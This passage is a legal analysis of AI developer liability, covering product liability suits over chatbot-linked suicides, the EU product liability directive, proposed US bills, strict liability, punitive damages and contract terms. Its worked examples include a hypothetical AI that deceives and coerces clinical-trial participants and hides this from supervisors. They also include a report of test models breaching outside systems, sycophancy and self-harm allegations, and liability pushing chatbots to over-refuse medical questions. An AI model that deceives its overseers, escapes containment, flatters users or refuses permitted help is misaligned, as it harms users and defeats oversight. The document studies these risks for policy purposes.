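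A manufacturing defect claim seldom fits, because everyone who uses a given version gets the same model. If a chatbot encourages self-harm, a court would probably call that a design defect, since every copy has the same tendency. A claimant might still argue that it is a manufacturing defect because the chatbot departs from the developer's written rules for how it should behave.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a safety attestation could even weaken the developer's legal position. If a company advertises that independent experts have checked its chatbot for risks to vulnerable users, the public may reasonably expect that chatbot to be safer than one from a rival that has made no such claim.

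Product liability also changes what the claimant has to prove about causation. In the earlier example, a negligence claim based on the missing test failed because there was only a 40% chance that the test would have averted the harm. In a California design-defect claim, the claimant need only connect the harm to the model's design and does not have to prove what a test would have found. Product liability could therefore make developers pay in cases where negligence law would not. The advantage is smaller in states that require an alternative design, because the claimant must show that the alternative would have prevented or reduced the injury. If the best available alternative had only a 40% chance of averting the harm, the claimant would face the same problem as in the negligence claim.

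### The ruling in Garcia

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, produced the best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, held that the Character.AI app was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its alleged failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment, and allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component to proceed.

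In that ruling, the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, so the ruling contains no finding that the app was defective or caused the death. Because the parties later settled, no appeals court will review it. Other judges may find its reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* pleads design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The Raines base their design claim partly on the consumer-expectations test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

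The Raines allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o to one week to release it before a competing announcement from Google. In its answer to the lawsuit, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI says that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including with "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and that the model passed. The company also alleges that Adam Raine had an existing mental illness. No court has yet decided which account is right.

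To prove a design defect, the Raines need evidence about how the model behaved and what a safer version would have done. Proof that the testing took a week is not enough. The shortened schedule would be more useful for showing that OpenAI should have known of a danger it did not warn about. It could also support punitive damages if the company knowingly took the risk.

Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports the claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. Of these seven cases and *Raine*, five concern deaths, two of them of minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

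In a memorandum asking for the cases to proceed together, the claimants' lawyers allege that OpenAI designed and distributed ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails". They also object to particular features, such as mannerisms that imitate human empathy and a memory that stores intimate details. Focusing on features is sensible after *Garcia*, because a judge can assess a memory feature as part of the design without treating each sentence the chatbot wrote as a product.

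The court orders of 2026 have mostly been about procedure:

- On 3 February, in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve suits. OpenAI supported the move, while the Raines and First County Bank, another claimant, opposed it. The order paused all twelve until a coordinating judge took over.
- On 13 April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to halt *Lyons v. OpenAI* in favour of a related state suit. As Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains, both suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The state case is about the killing, and the federal one is about his suicide.
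- Also in April, a San Francisco judge ordered that an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account stay blocked and that OpenAI hand over his chat logs to the woman suing the company. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI had already suspended the account when she sued. The order would have been of little use against someone running a downloaded model.

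None of these orders decided whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it is defective. By 1 December 2026, the coordinated group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI was still arguing that ChatGPT is a service, while the families argued that its design choices made it a defective product.

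*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports five private suits filed against OpenAI over two days in October, alongside eight by state attorneys general that mainly accuse it of misleading safety claims. Two of the private claimants say months of conversation with ChatGPT drove them into psychosis, according to their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026).

Other claimants allege bad medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure medication. The parents say the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence. That accusation may appeal to a jury, but it fits awkwardly with a product claim because medical treatment is a classic example of a service.

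### The European Union's new directive

In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 lists software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older models remain under the 1985 rules, but a developer that substantially modifies one through an update may bring it under the new rules.

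A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Ramakrishnan notes that its 1985 predecessor already referred to the expectations of "a person", which suits injured bystanders better than an American test based on what consumers expect.

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. This matters more in Europe than in the United States because many European legal systems have no equivalent of American discovery. If the developer fails to disclose what the court orders, the court presumes that the product was defective.

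However, the duty covers only evidence that the developer has. A company that hides bad test results risks the presumption, but one that never ran the test has no results to disclose. The claimant against that company will need one of the other presumptions:

- The court presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to protect against the kind of harm the claimant suffered.
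- It presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. This resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal for American negligence law.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

The developer can rebut each of these with evidence of its own.

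The presumption about safety requirements is the most relevant to an unattested model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to conduct adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. A claimant could argue that a developer that skipped these tests broke a mandatory safety requirement. Courts will have to decide whether the testing rules count as product safety requirements under the directive, and whether they were meant to prevent the particular injury. The second point will probably be easier to establish for the victim of a major cyberattack than for a single distressed user, because the rules target large-scale risks.

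Developers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The defence depends on what was discoverable, so a developer doesn't benefit from staying ignorant. Member states may restrict the defence in some circumstances.

Only human beings can be injured persons under the directive, though heirs and insurers may take over their claims. Compensation covers death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. It also does not cover purely economic loss, so a shopper defrauded by an AI sales agent would have to rely on other law.

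European courts may still have to decide whether harmful information can make a product defective. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because its health column gave harmful advice about applying horseradish to the skin. The new directive's preamble repeats that information is not a product. Developers may argue that a chatbot's bad advice is only information, while claimants will reply that the defect is in the software that produced it.

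The directive takes effect mainly through national legislation, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, but the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

### American bills that would make models products

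The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Injured people could sue a developer for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or supplying a system in an unreasonably dangerous condition. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue. A business that deployed someone else's system would be liable as a developer only in limited circumstances, such as when it had substantially changed the system. States could still give people stronger protection.

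The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that the advocacy group Future of Life Institute offered to state legislatures in July 2026, deals much more directly with testing. It would make every frontier model a product and its developer the manufacturer. When deciding whether a model was defective, a court would have to consider whether the developer's testing before deployment was reasonable in "scope, rigor, and independence". This testing includes looking for dangerous capabilities, having sufficiently independent people attack the model's safeguards, and retesting after a significant change. A developer that planned to publish the weights would have to consider whether others could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

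Developers would also have to keep their test results and incident reports for at least six years. If a company could not produce these records, the court could draw an adverse inference, meaning it could assume that the missing evidence would have counted against the company. The court could do this even if the developer had no test records because it never tested the model, so the bill addresses a problem that the European disclosure rule leaves open.

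Open-weight developers would find it hard to avoid liability by blaming other people's changes to their models. A developer stops being the manufacturer only if it proves that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not count as a substantial alteration, nor does any modification that the developer should have known its release would enable. Since developers know that users can remove the safeguards from open weights, many would remain liable for harm caused by models altered in this way.

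Independent testing would not guarantee protection from liability, because it is only one factor and complying with a voluntary standard does not by itself defeat a claim. The bill therefore gives developers an incentive to test but no certainty about how much testing is enough, unlike laws that promise legal protection in return for an attestation.

Dickinson (2026) opposes special statutes of this kind in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that general tort and contract rules can deal with new technology, while hurried legislation tends to entrench large companies and go out of date. *Garcia* gives this argument some support, since a judge applied ordinary product law to a chatbot without a new statute. But judge-made law develops only when courts decide cases. The settlement in *Garcia* ended one chance of an appellate ruling, and a developer that fears a bad precedent can pay to settle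 other cases. A statute could establish whether a model is a product without waiting for a court to rule.

### The limits of looking at the product

Ramakrishnan is open to strict liability for some especially bad model behaviour, such as encouraging a user's plainly psychotic delusions, but thinks product liability can only supplement negligence. One reason is that product liability requires a sale or commercial distribution, which excludes purely internal models.

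Open-weight models are a harder case. If a developer gives away a model to increase demand for its other products, a court might call the release a commercial distribution. If the developer has no commercial motive, product liability almost certainly does not apply, even though the injury may be exactly the same. The EU directive similarly excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But if the law covered non-commercial releases, a hobbyist who put the free model into an app could also be liable for the model's defects.

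Ramakrishnan's other main objection is that product liability directs jurors' attention to the finished product when the fault may lie in how the company tested or supervised it. Developers clearly design some parts of a chatbot, such as its standing instructions on how much to please the user. But training sets a model's weights through automated trial and error, and nobody chooses them individually. If the developer's mistake was to miss a dangerous tendency in those weights, it is better to ask jurors how much testing the company should have done than to confuse them with a question about "an alternative design".

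The same difficulty arises after release. Suppose software flags suspicious requests for employees to review, and the employees overlook a criminal preparing a cyberattack. The model itself may have no defect. If the developer uses a second model as the monitor, the court might have to decide whether that model is a component of the public product or a separate internal tool. In a negligence case, the court could instead ask whether the company had supervised its users with reasonable care.

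Catherine Sharkey, a leading advocate of product liability for AI, replies that claimants can use a developer's choices about training data and testing as evidence of a defect. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the focus on design will still distort how much weight those choices receive. Claimants can often plead negligence as well, but if they lose on defect, they may lose on negligence too. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that the jury could not find General Motors negligent in designing a Chevrolet Blazer if the design was not defective.

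The Future of Life Institute's bill would remove some of these difficulties by making testing, monitoring and access controls relevant to whether a model is defective. It would also help claimants by settling that a model is a product and by penalising missing records. But the resulting inquiry looks a lot like negligence, since courts would still have to decide what a reasonable developer should have done.

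Ramakrishnan's objections matter least in the kind of case claimants have brought most often so far, where a company offered a chatbot to the public and a user came to harm. They matter much more when the victim was not a user or the model was never released.

### Product liability in the three test cases

The user case fits product liability well if the court accepts that a chatbot is a product, because the developer supplied it commercially and the injured person used it. An ordinary consumer does not expect a chatbot to encourage self-harm, so the claimant could satisfy the consumer-expectations test without evidence about the developer's testing. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant could point to a safer design, such as a version that ended such conversations or directed the user to a crisis line. The missing tests would mainly support the claim that the developer should have known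 of the danger and warned about it. As in negligence, the hardest issue would probably be whether the chatbot caused the injury. In the EU, the claimant could also recover for medically recognised psychological harm without any bodily injury.

In the misuse case, the hospital patients can sue even though they never used the model, because American product liability now protects bystanders. But they may struggle to show a defect. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court dismissed bombing victims' claim against the maker of fertilizer used in the bomb because the fertilizer was no less safe than a farmer would expect. A developer could similarly argue that its model did what its users, including the criminal, expected. The risk-utility test is more promising for the patients if a version with better safeguards would have refused to help with the attack while still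 serving legitimate users.

Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. A victim's widow, who alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, disputes the company's reliance on the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

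European law does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim merely because a third party's act contributed to the damage, which would help the patients. They would still have to show that the model was defective. The directive would not apply if the criminal had downloaded a model that its developer released outside any commercial activity.

The internal-test case falls almost entirely outside product liability. The developer had not sold or distributed the model, so in the United States the damaged company would have to rely on negligence. The AI LEAD Act would probably not change this if courts read it as covering only systems that a developer supplies to others. The Future of Life Institute's bill might change it, because its definition of a deployer includes someone who operates a model for their own use. But the bill keeps existing defect doctrines and does not expressly remove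 the requirement of a sale or distribution.

The EU directive covers products first put into service without being sold, which could include some commercial uses of an internal model in Europe, though perhaps not a test. Either way, the company whose systems the model damaged would have no claim, because only individuals can claim under the directive.

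## Strict liability and harms larger than a developer can pay for

A developer can defend itself in a negligence case, and in much of product liability, by showing that it took care. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities removes that defence. A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for damage from flying debris even if it took every sensible precaution. If the same rule covered frontier models, a developer with an excellent safety attestation would owe its victims as much for the same harm as one that had tested nothing. Testing could still save the developer money by preventing accidents, but that incentive weakens once an accident could cost more than the company owns.

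### Abnormally dangerous activities

The doctrine descends from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of 1868 about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. American courts usually work from one of two editions of the *Restatement of Torts*. The Second Restatement (1977) lists six factors for judges to weigh, which Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, applies to AI:

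- how high the risk of some harm to people, land or belongings is
- how great the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether the activity suits the place where it happens
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The Third Restatement (2010) sets only two requirements for strict liability, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's teaching materials. The activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage".

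Common usage is one of six considerations under the Second Restatement, but it rules out strict liability under the Third. The usual justification is that people tend to accept familiar risks and worry about new ones, and that judges should respect those attitudes. Shavell (2024), a law and economics scholar, calls the requirement that an activity be uncommon a "serious mistake of policy" because it exempts every dangerous activity that is widespread.

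Courts have been reluctant to extend the doctrine. Federal judges refused to apply it to a company that shipped a hazardous chemical by rail, or to the manufacture of PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, according to notes on jury instructions from the Illinois Courts. Some commentators think the doctrine has almost died out because judges believe negligence law deters dangerous conduct well enough.

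### Do frontier models meet the test?

Applying the doctrine to frontier models requires showing that they pose a serious risk even when developers take reasonable care. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that they do, because nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable model reliably safe. A developer could follow every best practice and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. Weil quotes a 2024 letter in which Anthropic called best practices in AI safety "the subject of original scientific research". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a second model bill from July 2026, includes a similar premise in its findings.

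Henson tries to show the same thing with an algorithm that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It treated past medical spending as a sign of medical need, and so favoured white patients over equally ill Black patients. When researchers added health data, the bias fell by 84%. Henson treats the remaining 16% as a danger that reasonable care cannot remove, and concludes that the algorithm satisfies three of the six factors. This is weak evidence, since the 16% is only what remained after one correction. Henson also accepts that a court might find this harm foreseeable, in which case negligence may suit it better.

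The evidence about frontier models is stronger, but they do many things, most of them harmless. Ramakrishnan notes that supporters of strict liability could confine it to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen, and exclude ordinary ones, such as sending emails efficiently. Capabilities between these extremes are harder to classify. If attacking critical infrastructure without human help is abnormally dangerous, a court would still have to decide whether finding flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, is too. Ramakrishnan thinks a court could decide this only by comparing how much risk each capability creates and how good the reasons are for releasing it, which are questions it would ask in a negligence case.

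The next requirement for strict liability is that the activity not be in common usage. Weil says that training frontier models is clearly uncommon because it requires so much computing power. Ramakrishnan replies that dangerous capabilities will soon spread to many more developers, including some outside the United States. The outcome depends largely on whether a court describes the activity as training these models, which very few companies do, or using them, which a great many people do. The first description fits harm during training or testing, and the second fits harm from an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

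Henson would drop the common-usage factor for AI, arguing that people can't accept a risk when they don't know that anyone is using AI on them. There is some precedent for this, since the Second Restatement imposed strict liability for ground damage caused by aircraft, although flying was already common. Henson would also drop the factor about location, and add one that favours strict liability when even careful designers could not have foreseen the harm. The Third Restatement requires a foreseeable risk, so this new factor is compatible with it only if it is enough to foresee that a model might fail badly, without foreseeing how.

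Weil argues that courts should treat developing advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability, if they are persuaded that it poses a significant risk of human extinction. Treating any software project this way would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation", and a court that applied the present tests mechanically would probably not do so.

### The rule for sellers

Even if frontier AI is abnormally dangerous, its developer may not be strictly liable on that ground. Ramakrishnan explains that courts have generally applied strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to those who use dangerous things and refused to apply it to those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case against a gun manufacturer, the Oregon Supreme Court said that the danger must be inherent in the activity and not arise from improper use. By the same reasoning, a blasting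 company is strictly liable for its explosions, but its dynamite supplier is not.

Under the Third Restatement's test for strict liability, the risk must remain even when "all actors" take reasonable care. A criminal who attacks a hospital is not taking reasonable care, so a developer could argue that the test excludes the risk of deliberate misuse.

The comparison with a seller is more convincing when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it has then handed the model over, much as a gun shop hands over a gun. A developer that offers the model as a service still runs it on computers that it owns or rents, so a claimant can argue that the developer is carrying on the dangerous activity itself. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might share strict liability. If courts held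 hosts strictly liable but not developers that only publish weights, they would reward developers for choosing open weights, the form of release that they cannot reverse.

### Benefits that developers are not paid for

Weil argues on economic grounds that developers will take too many risks as long as they don't pay for the risks they impose on other people. Strict liability would make a developer count those risks as its own costs. It would also give the developer reason to look for precautions that no court or regulator yet knows to demand, whereas negligence law gives it reason to take only well-established ones. Society would not have to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is, because a developer that was right to think its model safe would have little to pay.

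Ramakrishnan's main objection is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their models either. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $50 million, give other people $200 million of benefits they don't pay for, and cause $100 million of expected harm. The release would have a net value to society of $150 million. But under strict liability the developer would lose $50 million, so it would not release the model.

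The effect would go well beyond release decisions. For example, people may ask a chatbot about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it will train the chatbot to refuse far too often. It might also avoid the consumer market, where some users will have mental health problems, and sell only to businesses. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably already driven useful products, including vaccines, off the market or reduced their supply.

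Weil and Shavell reply that governments can reward the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI that help the public most, while developers still pay for the harm they do. Excusing developers from paying for some of that harm is also a subsidy, but it is poorly targeted.

This reply works for the decision to release a model, but not for the decision to answer a medical question. A developer with a large research grant keeps it whether the chatbot answers or refuses, but can be sued only if the chatbot answers. As Ramakrishnan points out, the government would have to subsidise particular abilities in particular circumstances to change that, which would take great expertise and is unlikely to happen soon.

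Ramakrishnan's objection is strongest for everyday information, because the public loses a great deal when a model refuses to discuss medicine. It is much weaker for instructions on making a pathogen, which hardly anyone needs. Hacking falls in between, since the same abilities help both attackers and defenders, and Ramakrishnan calls the overall effect on cybersecurity an open empirical question. This pattern gives some support to a rule limited to catastrophes.

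### The Future of Life Institute's bill

The Future of Life Institute's bill is such a rule. It declares the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous by statute, so claimants would not have to overcome the common-usage bar or the rule for sellers. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
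- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months

The bill covers companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a figure that each state could change. A company whose training runs all fell below the threshold would not be covered, even if it built an equally dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a two-page summary, describes the threshold as applying to the model, but the bill applies it to the developer. One run above the threshold would therefore bring all of a company's sufficiently dangerous general-purpose models under the bill.

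If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them, and that developer could then seek contributions from the rest. A developer that published weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of the release, including those caused by altered versions. Businesses that merely use or resell a model would be exempt from this liability, though not from existing law. Developers could not argue in their defense that the model acted autonomously.

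Because the bill classifies harms, courts would not have to decide whether most capabilities are dangerous or ordinary. The model must be capable of causing a catastrophe, but that is easy to prove once it has caused one. Separate deaths count towards the total of 100 if they fall within 12 months and involve models from the same developer. A popular chatbot that contributed to 100 suicides or fatal overdoses in a year would meet this threshold, so the bill could still lead developers to make medical answers excessively cautious.

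Some supporters of liability without fault would not start with catastrophes. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes no-fault compensation for physical injuries from products such as self-driving cars and medical AI, provided the remaining risk is insurable, a condition that excludes the largest disasters. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, also expect strict liability to suit some uses of AI and negligence or product liability to suit others.

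### Punitive damages for near misses

Some harms are too large for any court to make the developer pay for. Weil points out that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a company whose model killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had compensated their families. Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risks when a smaller harm occurs.

Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug that can't recruit enough participants honestly. The system deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants receives another $20 million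 in punitive damages.

The $2 billion award makes the developer bear the whole catastrophic risk only if a near miss was certain to happen. If the chance of a near miss was one in ten, the award would have to be $20 billion for the developer to pay $2 billion on average. The scheme therefore depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes, as Weil acknowledges. With 1,000 near misses for every $1 trillion catastrophe, an award of $1 billion per near miss would be enough. With only ten, each award would have to be $100 billion, which could itself bankrupt the developer.

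The law also limits punitive damages. They normally require malice or recklessness, and judges dislike awards that are a high multiple of the compensation. In the clinical trial example, the multiple is 200. A state legislature could change the malice requirement fairly easily, but the limit on multiples rests partly on the constitutional right to due process.

The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that regulators need similar estimates, and must make them earlier, before anyone can learn from the system's failure. That is true, but a jury's error has more direct consequences. If the jury put the chance at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million.

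Strict liability under the Future of Life Institute's bill applies only when the harm reaches one of the thresholds, so the bill does not address near misses. Weil criticised Anthropic's 2024 letter for a similar omission. Henson, by contrast, would borrow from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of nuclear operators and requires them to insure. Weil argues that a cap makes sense for a system designed mainly to compensate victims, but not for one meant to deter catastrophes.

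### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

A company that cannot pay the damages a court would award is judgment-proof, and the part it can't pay does not deter it. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability works worse than negligence in this situation, and gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. The chance of that harm is 2% without a safety programme, and the developer can reduce it by choosing a basic, advanced or comprehensive programme.

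Ramakrishnan gives the price and effect of each programme but does not work out what the developer would choose. Each total below is the price of a programme plus the expected loss from a disaster. In a disaster, the developer can lose at most $5 billion, while society loses the full $200 billion.

| Safety programme | Price | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
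|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic programme because it has the lowest expected cost, at $60 million. Society would be much better off with the comprehensive programme.

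Negligence can do better than strict liability because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million on it and avoid liability. The basic programme would still have an expected cost of $60 million, so the developer chooses the advanced one.

If the court requires the comprehensive programme, negligence liability won't induce the developer to adopt it. Complying would cost $200 million, so the developer would rather buy the basic programme and risk bankruptcy, at an expected cost of $60 million. Even having no programme has an expected cost of only $100 million, so the threat of damages could never make it worthwhile to spend $200 million. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives this developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the two more expensive programmes, but on these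 figures it does so only for the advanced one.

Under the Hand formula, a court should require the comprehensive programme, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced programme and reduces expected harm by a further $800 million. But this developer would provide less safety if the court set the standard correctly than if it set the standard too low.

The advantage of negligence also depends on proof of causation. The advanced programme would halve the risk that the basic one leaves, so there is exactly a 50% chance that it would have prevented the disaster, just short of the balance of probabilities, which requires more than 50%. If a court applied that test rigidly, a developer with the basic programme would escape liability at a total cost to itself of $10 million, and negligence would produce no more safety than strict liability. A jury that had heard strong evidence of carelessness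 might well apply the test less strictly.

A richer developer has more to lose, so it has more reason to spend the extra $150 million on the comprehensive programme. Under negligence, if the programme is the legal standard of care, the spending becomes worthwhile once the developer's assets pass about $30 billion. Under strict liability the threshold is about $37.5 billion, because the developer would still have to pay in the 0.1% of cases where the disaster happened despite the programme.

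A very large developer would be far above both figures. If investors value a company at $1.75 trillion, even a twentieth of that is $87.5 billion. A company can't pay damages with its market value, much of which would vanish after a disaster, but its shareholders could lose that value, which gives them reason to insist on precautions. In the $200 billion example, a developer of this size would choose the comprehensive programme under strict liability, or under negligence if the court required it.

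The problem remains for smaller developers, including any that publish powerful weights but have little money, and for the largest companies when the possible harm runs into trillions of dollars. Ramakrishnan describes a developer choosing between a release with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and a more profitable one with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Choosing the second raises society's expected losses by $40 billion. Under strict liability, a company with $1.75 trillion to lose would count only $7.5 billion of that increase, and a company with less than $1 trillion would count none of it.

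Another possible advantage of negligence over strict liability is that it gives a developer's lawyers more influence inside the company. Ramakrishnan observes that under negligence, they can tell executives that following the best testing practices may save the company from ruin. They can't say this under strict liability, since the company would be liable however well it had tested. Programmers and businesspeople who care less about legal risk may then have more say in decisions.

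### Gambling for survival

Liability can make a developer more reckless after it has caused a disaster. The victims may take years to win their case, and in the meantime the developer knows it will probably go bankrupt. Another risky release might earn enough to save it, a bet that economists call gambling for resurrection. If the release goes wrong, the shareholders lose nothing they weren't already going to lose.

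Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets expects to owe $20 billion to the victims of a disaster it caused. If it stays cautious, its shareholders will be left with nothing. It could instead rush out a new model that has a 20% chance of earning $30 billion and an 80% chance of causing another disaster. If the gamble succeeds, the company pays the victims and has $15 billion left. A 20% chance of $15 billion is worth $3 billion to the shareholders, no matter how much harm the second disaster would do to everyone else.

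Ramakrishnan suggests that a negligence standard might reduce this temptation. The developer would have some hope of winning the first case, and reckless behavior while the case is pending could turn the jury against the developer. But any liability large enough to threaten bankruptcy creates the temptation to some degree. Even a government bailout would not remove it entirely, because executives could still lose their own wealth and status if the company failed.

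### Strict liability in the three test cases

The user case is a poor fit for the abnormally dangerous activities doctrine. The user's injuries are physical, but talking to a chatbot is a common activity, and a court would struggle to call the ability to hold a conversation abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's bill would help only if the developer's models had caused enough other deaths or serious injuries in the same 12 months. A large developer could easily afford to compensate one user, so the judgment-proof problem barely applies.

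In the misuse case, the rule for sellers is an obstacle for the patients, especially if the criminal downloaded the weights. The criminal's intent is another obstacle. Under the Second Restatement, a defendant remains strictly liable when another person's negligence or recklessness contributes to the harm, but vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016) notes that the Restatement takes no position on intentional acts. The bill would make the patients' claim much easier if they could show that the attack significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. An attack on one hospital might not be enough. An attack on a state's whole hospital system probably would be, but a small open-weight developer would be less able to pay for that larger harm.

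Strict liability best suits harm caused during a developer's internal tests. The developer is running the model itself, so it cannot claim to be only a seller, and very few companies test frontier models. Porcaro makes this argument about OpenAI's test models, which breached at least four outside systems in July 2026. OpenAI did not realise for nearly a week that it was responsible for the breach at Hugging Face. But Porcaro also says OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards, which suggests a negligence claim might succeed anyway.

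Strict liability would matter more if the developer had secured its testing environment well and the model had escaped anyway. Even then, the damaged company would have to show physical harm, such as ruined machines. Porcaro accepts that courts have traditionally not applied the doctrine to stolen data or financial loss. The bill would cover the developer even though it had released nothing, but only if the damage reached one of the thresholds. Under Weil's proposal, by contrast, modest damage could lead to a large award, because the jury would have to estimate how much worse the escape could have been and add punitive damages for that risk.

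## Contracts and insurance

Businesses often agree in advance who will pay for a loss instead of leaving the question to tort law, and they may also pay an insurer to take over part of the risk. Under contract law, unlike negligence law, a company that breaks a promise owes damages even if it took every care, and those damages can cover purely economic loss. So if a developer promised that a specific model had passed a specific test, a customer who lost money because it hadn't could sue without proving carelessness or physical injury. The large developers' standard terms contain no such promise, and they sharply limit what a customer can recover for anything else.

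### What the standard terms provide

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individual ChatGPT users outside Europe. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover individual Claude users, and its *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that build on Claude. Under all three, the developer supplies its service "as is" and disclaims any warranty that the model is accurate or fit for a particular purpose. The terms also contain indemnities, which are promises to pay for legal claims that outsiders bring against the other party.

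| Terms | Most the developer owes | Indemnities | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Users that are businesses indemnify OpenAI; individuals don't | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days; no class actions |
| Anthropic, consumer | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Users indemnify Anthropic for claims arising from their use | Courts in San Francisco |
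| Anthropic, business | 12 months' fees, except under its indemnity | Anthropic covers intellectual property claims; customers cover claims over their inputs or forbidden uses | Arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin; no class actions |

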